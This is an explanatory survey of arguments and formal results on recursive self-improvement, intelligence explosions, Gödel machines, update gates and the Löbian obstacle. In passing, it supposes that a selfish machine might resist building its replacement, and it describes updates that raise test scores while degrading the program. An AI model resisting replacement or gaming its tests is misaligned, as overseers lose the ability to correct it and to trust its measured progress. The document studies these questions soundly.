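# Machine discovery and learning algorithms as routes to self-improving AI and a singularity

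## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress fit into months or less. The idea depends on a loop in which people build AI systems, some of those systems make discoveries, and a few of those discoveries are better ways to build AI systems. The better systems may then repeat the loop faster. Parts of this loop already exist. The dispute is about how strong it is and whether it strengthens or weakens with each cycle.

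The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it stayed docile enough to explain how to control it. One of the argument's unstated premises is that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

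The word "singularity" entered the discussion mainly through the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's passage at length. Vinge argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, they will create still greater minds on a shorter time scale. He added that nobody living before that change can foresee what follows it, since "our models must be discarded". John von Neumann had earlier used the word for the quickening pace of technology in general. Vinge used it mainly for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whether through AI or another route such as close links between people and computers. He expected this between 2005 and 2030.

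In a growth model, a singularity has a narrower meaning: a finite date at which a curve goes to infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, point out that people now use the word for any rapid take-off of AI, including growth that never reaches infinity. Humans could become unable to predict events even if no curve went to infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone who works on these curves expects a real quantity to follow one to the end; some factor that the model leaves out will become dominant before that date.

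### Answers, learners and improvers

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system changes itself in response to data. A junk-mail filter, for example, keeps a score for every word. Each time the user marks a message as junk, the filter raises the scores of the words in that message, and after a few weeks it catches most lottery scams. The scores are what the filter has learned, and the rule for changing them is its learning algorithm. A programmer wrote that rule, and it stays the same however much mail the filter processes. Large AI models also learn by adjusting numbers, but they have billions of them.

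Machine discovery is a program finding something not known before, such as a law, a proof, an algorithm or a learning rule. In an everyday case, a bus company might have a computer try millions of timetables and keep the one that serves every stop with the fewest buses, which may be one that no planner had thought of. An evaluator is the test, score or proof checker that a search process uses to judge whether a candidate is better, and in this case it is the count of buses. If the company forgot to count missed connections, the computer could return a timetable full of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that the evaluator was the recurring bottleneck. Systems that train on their own output do well in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers, and worse where no machine can.

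Sometimes a program discovers a learning algorithm. For example, a second program could try thousands of rules for changing the word scores and keep the rule whose filters catch the most junk after a week of mail. Researchers call it meta-learning when one learning process finds or tunes another learning algorithm.

An improvement in AI can be a better answer (a chatbot rereads its draft and fixes an error), a better learner (a training procedure gets more out of the same data) or a better improver (a system becomes better at finding training procedures). Students can improve in the same three ways. A student who corrects a mistake in an essay improves only that essay. One who discovers that self-testing works better than rereading will do better in every subject from then on. One who gets better at discovering study methods, perhaps by recording which ones worked, will find the next method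 sooner. Better answers and better learners contribute to an explosion only to the extent that they lead to a better improver.

Repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement, as Wen (2026) points out in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. A program that searches for timetables all night may find a better one every hour without any change in how it searches. Wen finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but that no study yet shows reliably accelerating self-improvement.

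### Three claims, and why the third does not follow from the second

People who argue about an intelligence explosion often conflate three claims. The first, the discovery claim, is that machines can discover new things. It is true, and recent examples are substantial. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that proved that solutions to a forced version of the equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, uncovered nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system, and found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers).

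The feedback claim is the stronger claim that some discoveries make AI better at making discoveries. Most do not. For example, a system that proves a theorem about fluids does not become better at research by doing so. Faster matrix multiplication does help, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and faster training leaves more computing time for the next experiment. Ord lists a 2022 discovery of this sort among the early, minor cases of AI helping to build AI, along with a 2016 experiment in which AI found better procedures for training neural networks.

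A common measure of such gains is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700.

The explosion claim is that the gains compound fast enough to run away. It needs its own evidence, because the feedback claim can be true without it. Suppose researchers start the loop with one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and each round's gain helps produce the next. If the successive gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, measured in doublings, the feedback claim is true, but the total never exceeds 2 doublings, a fourfold improvement. If every gain is 1 doubling, progress is steady, and if the gains keep growing,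 as in 1, 1.5, 2.25, they run away.

| Each gain, compared with the one before | First gains | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.75 | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| A tenth smaller | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 2.71 | 6.5 | just under 10 |
| The same | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| A tenth larger | 1, 1.1, 1.21 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 |
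| Half as large again | 1, 1.5, 2.25 | 4.75 | 113 | 1.3 billion |

The outcome depends on whether the ratio of each gain to the one before is above or below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls a closely related quantity the reproduction number, a term epidemiologists use for the number of people each infected person infects. In Burtsev's model, it compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds. They argue that even machines that design machines may produce no explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something scarce such as computing power.

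The table also shows that the question is hard to settle early. After three rounds, a loop that will level off at 10 doublings has produced 2.71, while one that will grow without limit has produced 3.31. Nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two with confidence.

Speed is a poor guide too. Suppose that people keep contributing after the first push, adding one fresh doubling every round, while the loop passes on half of each round's gain to the next. Progress then climbs towards two doublings a round and levels off. The AI has permanently doubled the pace of research, which would be a very large effect, but there is no explosion. Burtsev concludes more generally that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, since a lab can also speed up by spending more on people and computers, and a loop that has only just begun to amplify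 may still be slow.

The ratio can change over time. In Burtsev's model, it can rise above 1 for a while and then fall back as the good ideas run out. Such a rise could still produce years of progress in months. That would count as an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, but not in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, where capability goes to infinity in finite time.

The length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, also matters. If every round takes a year, even the bottom row of the table never reaches infinity. But if the rounds take a year, then six months, then three months and so on, one doubling per round would produce growth without limit within two years, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

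### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but writers disagree about how much of it must be in place before the term applies. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several decades of definitions of RSI and related terms. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sort current uses of RSI by strictness. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic require full autonomy.

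The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can shift within weeks. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI "speeding up" AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and added that "we are not there yet". Clark has since called that version "maximalist" RSI, as distinct from a "prosaic" RSI in which AI labs see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", which covers much of the ordinary work at AI companies today.

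Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, makes a similar distinction between weak and strong recursion in the newsletter essay *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input to better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion would be a technology that plans and carries out the development of its own successor, which Ball says has never happened. The choice of definition affects how people interpret data. If a company's models start to improve twice as fast because its staff use AI, RSI is under way by Karpathy's definition but has not begun by Favaro and Clark's. By Lambert's definition, a single doubling of speed is not enough to tell.

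The most useful definition of recursive self-improvement is broad and close to Ord's. It includes any process in which an AI helps produce a successor that is better at producing further successors, even if people do most of the work or the process fades out. An AI that writes training code for the next model qualifies if the next model is better at such work, but an AI that writes code for a shopping website does not. This definition leaves the strength of the feedback loop to be measured.

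The stronger possibilities have their own names. Cunningham and colleagues avoid RSI as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. This is separate from autonomy. Progress in a fully automated laboratory could still slow toward a halt if each generation's gains were half the size of the last, while AI that raised human researchers' productivity steeply enough could in principle make progress accelerate without limit.

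### What kinds of evidence there are

The discovery claim is the easiest to test, because one proof that a checker accepts, or one algorithm that measurably beats its predecessors, is enough to establish the claim for its field. The histories of early discovery programs and the experiments in which language models search for programs and proofs are direct evidence about this claim. They are evidence about the feedback claim only when the discovery is used in AI research.

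Testing the feedback claim properly requires putting a discovery back into the system and seeing whether the system then discovers more. Experiments with learned learning algorithms, and with systems that modify or train themselves, come closest to this, though they usually run for few rounds, on small problems, with an evaluator that people chose. Tests that give AI systems research tasks show whether AI could take over the human part of this loop, but they don't feed the results back into the system. Observations inside AI companies are at the right scale, but they mostly measure uplift, which is how much more a researcher or an organisation produces with AI than without it. These measurements are hard to interpret because the companies are adding staff and computers at the same time.

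The evidence on the explosion claim is indirect, because a full-scale experiment would risk causing the explosion. Arguments from first principles set out what would have to be true. Theorems establish what an idealised program could or could not do, under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Growth models predict whether progress will fade, hold steady or run away, given an assumed strength of feedback. Statistical estimates of how quickly research gets harder supply some of the numbers these models need, but they come from decades in which people did nearly all the research. Experiments over many rounds can add a little if they record whether the gains shrink. Forecasts can address all three claims, but they are judgements about the other evidence, and their weight should depend on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

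## Arguments from first principles for and against an intelligence explosion

Good presented the case for an intelligence explosion as a deduction, but only its first step, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, follows from the definition. The further step to an explosion needs premises that Good left unstated. With those filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every person at every intellectual activity (a definition).
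2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity (hard to dispute).
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can (this follows).
4. Designing minds is one skill among others and improves along with them, so a better machine is also a better designer (unstated and empirical).
5. Each gain in ability brings a comparable gain in design ability, so the steps do not shrink (unstated and empirical).
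6. Nothing else limits the process, such as a shortage of computers, slow experiments or an unwilling machine (unstated and empirical).
7. So machines far beyond human ability soon follow.

With all of these premises, the argument is valid, provided that someone builds the first such machine. The link between general ability and design ability is easy to overlook because Good's definition already includes design, but the definition covers only the first machine. That machine's successor might be better at medicine but no better at designing machines.

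Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in stages in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, and that AI+ and then AI++ will each follow within decades, unless a "defeater" such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest prevents this.

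One argument for AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The argument for AI+ is that most ways of building software leave room for improvement. A better learning algorithm would probably take a human-level system further, whereas making a simulation of a human brain more exact would not by itself make it more intelligent.

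Chalmers argues by mathematical induction for the step from AI+ to AI++, which is Good's intelligence explosion. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and each machine can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, then the machines' intelligence will eventually exceed any given level. At 10% per generation, reaching 100 times the starting level takes 49 generations.

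The induction is valid, but it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural threat to this thesis. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5% and so on, each machine is still more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

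Chalmers's one piece of evidence for the thesis is that Alan Turing was better at design than an average person by a relatively small margin, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Thorstad is right that the example cannot support a rule meant to hold for dozens of generations. The rule could still be true, but the argument's main premise is left with almost no evidence.

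*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the assumption, used in some predictions of an explosion, that all minds fall on a single scale of intelligence. One version of Chalmers's argument for an explosion replaces "intelligence" with G, which is any ability that helps a system build systems with more G, such as programming skill. Suppose people score 100 on G and can build a system that scores 110. If the ability to create G rises at least in proportion to G, this system can build at least 1.1 times the best that people can build, which is at least 121. The system that scores 121 can then build one that scores at least 133, and so on.

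This version is easier to test, because researchers can try to measure programming skill. But an explosion in programming skill would matter much less if it did not also improve other abilities, such as skill at science. Whether it would is a further empirical question.

### Speed, numbers or intelligence

Some versions of the argument need no gain in intelligence. In 1996 the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned that if computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on these computers, then each doubling takes half as long as the last and speed becomes infinite in a finite time. He later dropped the argument. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, though either would strengthen the other.

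Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers a society of minds inside a computer. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. If the extra power is used to add more minds, the society may invent more per year, but no individual becomes more intelligent. If computing power stays fixed, Hutter finds an explosion implausible even with better algorithms. This last judgement is weaker than it looks because, although fixed hardware limits what programs can do, gains in algorithmic efficiency since GPT-2 suggest that the limit may be far away.

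The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly argues that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks, as the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts. This is a good objection to equating speed with intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AI research could speed up, because a program that can already do a researcher's job would only have to become faster or more numerous.

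It is disputed whether adding copies of an AI would help as much as adding people. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, assume by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A commenter on the paper objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two people, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies can retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people must accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter then granted that a few copies might increase output in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by copies to share one set of blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Both points are plausible, and an experiment that varied the number of copies could test them.

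Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. Noughts and crosses can be played perfectly, so intelligence could not explode in a world that consisted only of that game. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as average performance across all environments, weighted towards simple ones. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, so intelligence measured this way cannot grow to infinity. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the top score, though no real computer could run it.

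But the choice of scale is partly a convention. If I is the score, 1/(1 − I) ranks machines in the same order but turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. Scores that approach 1 on the original scale therefore grow without limit on the new one. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but adds that a tiny lead on it might still decide who wins a competition. So a claim that intelligence will explode has no definite meaning until its author specifies a scale.

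### What thinking buys

In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to move the debate from definitions to quantities. The key issue, in his view, is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve its algorithms and get more computing power. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believes these returns follow, so that everyone could see which ones the historical record rules out.

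Human evolution is part of that record. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and natural selection favours a larger brain only if the benefits outweigh this burden. Since our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, Yudkowsky infers that each increase brought a larger benefit than the one before, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. The inference is indirect, as a richer diet could also have made large brains easier to sustain. More importantly, natural selection, not earlier brains, designed the larger ones. The record may be evidence that extra brainpower was valuable, but it cannot show what happens when a mind uses its extra brainpower to improve itself.

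François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras neural network library, drew the opposite lesson from the history of science. In the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet called science perhaps the closest thing we can observe to a self-improving AI, since its results include better tools for doing science. Yet Chollet judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet adds that the growing number of published papers measures the resources science consumes and is a poor measure of what it achieves.

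Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had also claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky offers the world economy as a counterexample. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn from scratch, whereas knowledge can be copied between programs. The point about copying is strong, but the one about bureaucracy is little more than an opinion.

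Chollet's argument also depends on how progress is measured. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, the number of doublings grows linearly while efficiency itself grows exponentially. Linear progress in science is evidence against an explosion only if the quantity that grows linearly is also the one that feeds back into research.

Thorstad compares the slowdown to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are warier and deeper. Economists have measured such declines in research productivity in fields from drugs to computer chips. Thorstad argues that AI researchers will face the same decline because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in whoever works on it.

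This is a good reason to expect improvements to get harder to find, but they won't necessarily come more slowly, because the effort put into finding them may grow too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. In an AI feedback loop, effort and skill grow along with the difficulty Thorstad describes, and we can't tell from logic alone which grows faster.

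Thorstad also argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. This justifies starting with a low probability only for that strong form of the claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. However, the chess and Go figures use Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. This objection does not apply to the weather figures.

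### Minds, surroundings and the "self"

Chollet's best-known objection is that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, including a body, a culture and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long, and a child who grows up without human company does not develop human abilities. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

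The theorem is true, but it does not support the conclusion. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a rule for predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. With enough flips, it gets close to the true probability for any coin, whereas a rule that always answers 73% is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Neither rule beats guessing when averaged over every possible sequence, but most of those sequences are patternless noise, and in a world with patterns some methods are more general than others.

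Chollet has a stronger argument when he says that a mind needs experience. Yudkowsky agrees, but objects that the amount needed may not be enough to slow progress. The example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. But a program can easily and immediately determine who has won from the rules of Go. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that self-generated practice leads to improvement when something independent determines what counts as success. In broad self-improvement, the evaluator may itself need to improve, and the system can then wrongly treat its answers as correct because they agree with its own judgments.

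Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, builds on this by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. Much recent progress has come from training on checkable tasks, and Salvaggio argues that success there does not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need, such as recognising that a line of research has failed. Copies of one model that feed on their own output would be like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces nothing but a howl. (A howling loudspeaker is in fact a runaway loop, and its volume rises until the amplifier can give no more. Salvaggio's complaint is that what it amplifies is noise.)

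The comparison works for a sealed system, but an AI company gets feedback from its models' experiments, tests of its code, and complaints from staff and customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself and can happen through a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. If so, the "self" that improves is the organisation, and Salvaggio's objection becomes an empirical question about how much of the organisation's judgement machines can take over before the quality of research falls.

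### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if machines could take over most of the work, the rest might limit their progress. In the same interview, Chollet says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and one-tenth cannot, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. If a fraction f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest runs s times faster, the whole runs 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. With f at one-tenth, speeding up everything else a thousandfold makes the whole 9.9 times faster.

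Yudkowsky also expects some loss, guessing in the reply to Chollet that running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress by only 50 times. By the same formula, this assumes that about 2% of the work would stay at the old speed. The disagreement is therefore about the size of that fraction, which observers of real AI laboratories could try to measure. Thorstad's ceiling would rule out growth to infinity but still allow a decade of progress in little more than a year, which most people would call an explosion.

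The laws of physics also set limits, since energy and matter are finite and nothing travels faster than light. Chalmers accepts that these limits would eventually stop any explosion, but sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them. Yudkowsky compares the explosion to a supernova, which is extremely hot even though its temperature is finite. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel point out in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that Good's idea was more about how the explosion begins than how it ends. We can therefore infer little about its early speed from the existence of a distant limit.

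Practical constraints could matter much sooner. Thorstad notes that better hardware needs mines, factories and a lot of energy, and that nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software improvements avoid some of this delay if existing computers are enough to test them.

Growth can also slow well before it reaches any physical limit. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that fitted world population growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but its growth then slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Genewein and colleagues expect AI progress to follow an S-shaped curve eventually too, but say that nobody yet knows at what point it will start to slow.

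## What has been proved about programs that improve themselves

Some researchers have specified self-improving programs exactly, so that they could prove theorems about them, unlike Good and Chalmers, whose arguments were about machines that nobody had described in detail.

### Trying every program at once

Suppose a programmer has two programs that solve the same problem and doesn't know which is faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised in 1973, extends this idea to every possible program.

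There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have equal shares of the computer's time. Levin search gives a program of l bits a share of 2^−l, so each extra bit halves the share. It checks every output and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of l bits would solve the problem in time t, including the time to check its answer, the search takes at most 2^l × t. Hutter (2002) recounts this bound in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

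For a 20-bit program the overhead is a factor of about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). If the program takes one second by itself, the search may take 12 days. For a 30-bit program, which is shorter than four characters of ordinary text, it may take 34 years. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical slowdown at far more than 10^1000. A program of a little over 400 characters is long enough to reach 10^1000.

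Levin search is nevertheless optimal in a technical sense. Its overhead is a constant factor that depends on the length of the solution program, not on the size of the problem, and computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare how running times grow. The result assumes that answers can be checked quickly. This is true of factoring a number, since multiplying the factors is easy, but not of judging a research plan.

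The search never changes its own rule, so it does not improve itself, but experience can make solutions shorter. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes an observation by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field, that programs for new tasks can reuse parts of earlier solutions. If a library of these parts cuts a 20-bit program to 12 bits, the overhead falls from about a million to 4,096. This is a feedback loop, but the mathematics does not determine how much each solved problem shortens the next solution.

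Hutter removed the huge multiplier with an algorithm that spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit, a tenth working out those limits, and the rest running the program with the best limit so far. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus some extra terms, including a fixed delay that roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is very short, the bound on this delay exceeds 10^300 steps.

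### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber designed a machine that can rewrite all of its software, including the part that looks for improvements. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, and it works as follows:

1. Programmers give the machine a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life.
2. They also give it axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever they know about its environment.
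3. One part of the software works on ordinary tasks. Another part, the proof searcher, tries out programs that write proofs, and gives shorter ones more time, as in Levin search.
4. If the searcher proves that a particular rewrite has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code, the machine makes the rewrite. Otherwise it leaves its code alone.

The machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity. Programmers have long known how to write short programs that print their own text.

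Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This is because the expected utility of carrying on with the present code already takes into account every rewrite that the machine might find later. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. One rewrite would delete the proof searcher and use the freed time to earn 12 points an hour, or 1,200 in total. If the searcher would find a way to earn 15 points an hour after ten more hours, waiting would earn 100 points in those ten hours and 1,350 in the remaining 90, or 1,450 in total. No correct proof could then show that the first rewrite is better than waiting, even though it earns more per hour than the present code.

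The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false, and if they describe the environment incorrectly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

The theorem also does not guarantee fast improvement. It applies only once the machine has found a proof, which could take almost any length of time because the first proof searcher has the overhead of Levin search. A rewrite could remove much of this overhead, but the slow searcher would first have to find that rewrite and prove that it is worth making. Some good rewrites may have no proof at all, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorem sets no minimum size for the gains either, so a machine that makes one rewrite, saves 1% of its time and never finds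 another would satisfy it.

Some proofs might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the time it takes to install if the machine will run for a long time. But nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove that a change to a language model will make it more useful, so later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test changes instead.

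### What an automatic test can guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, studied automatic gates, which are programs that accept or reject each proposed update to an AI system. They proved that no gate can always reach a verdict, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They also wrote the core of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

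For any gate, the proof constructs a candidate program that the gate judges wrongly. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then fails its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code does not prevent this, though hiding the code makes such a candidate harder to construct.

This worst-case result shows that for every gate, some candidate fools it, but does not estimate how often ordinary updates would do so. It also assumes that programs may run for any length of time, whereas real tests have time limits. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a gate can try each one. The trick then fails, because a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself runs out of time. The gate can find an improvement whenever the list contains one, but only as measured by the time-limited test.

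A better test score may not mean a better system. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise the score and make the program worse. With ten tasks, the original program solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Test score | Tasks solved in all |
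|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The loss in this series involves no deliberate cheating, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would expose it. This simple example is probably more relevant in practice than the impossibility theorem, because its assumptions are close to those of real AI development, where engineers choose updates by their scores on limited tests.

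A system that accepts a change only when it can prove the change is an improvement will not accept false improvements if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real ones. This also applies to the Gödel machine.

### Why a machine cannot vouch for a successor like itself

A further difficulty arises when a machine that relies on proof is to build another one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

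Suppose a machine acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The machine can't check the successor's proofs in advance, so it needs a general principle, "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe". But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T proves "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S.

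The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if T proves L, then S". Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so, and the two together give S. So if T proves L, then T proves S, and this argument can itself be carried out in T.
2. Combined with the starting assumption, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then S".
3. That sentence is L, so T has now proved L.
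4. T can verify that it has proved L, and S follows by step 2.

If T could prove the principle for every statement, it could prove it for "1 = 2" and would then prove that 1 = 2. So a consistent machine cannot give blanket approval to a successor that reasons as it does, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. A machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong enough system can prove a weaker one correct, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

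The obstacle affects a Gödel machine whenever the benefit of a rewrite depends on later proofs being right. It does not stop today's AI systems from improving, because AI companies approve new models based on tests. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to generative models of increasing size and concludes that unrestricted self-verification is impossible at every size. The paper treats each model as a consistent set of axioms, which poorly describes a language model that makes mistakes and contradicts itself.

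Some replies still rely on proof but restrict what the successor does or how it reasons. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, so the original machine never has to trust it in general. This is safe but gives up much of the benefit of a faster successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's result.

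Other replies replace certainty with probability. The best developed is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. They proved that the algorithm learns to trust its own later judgements. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, its current probability is also roughly 90% or more. This escapes Löb's theorem because the trust is approximate. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

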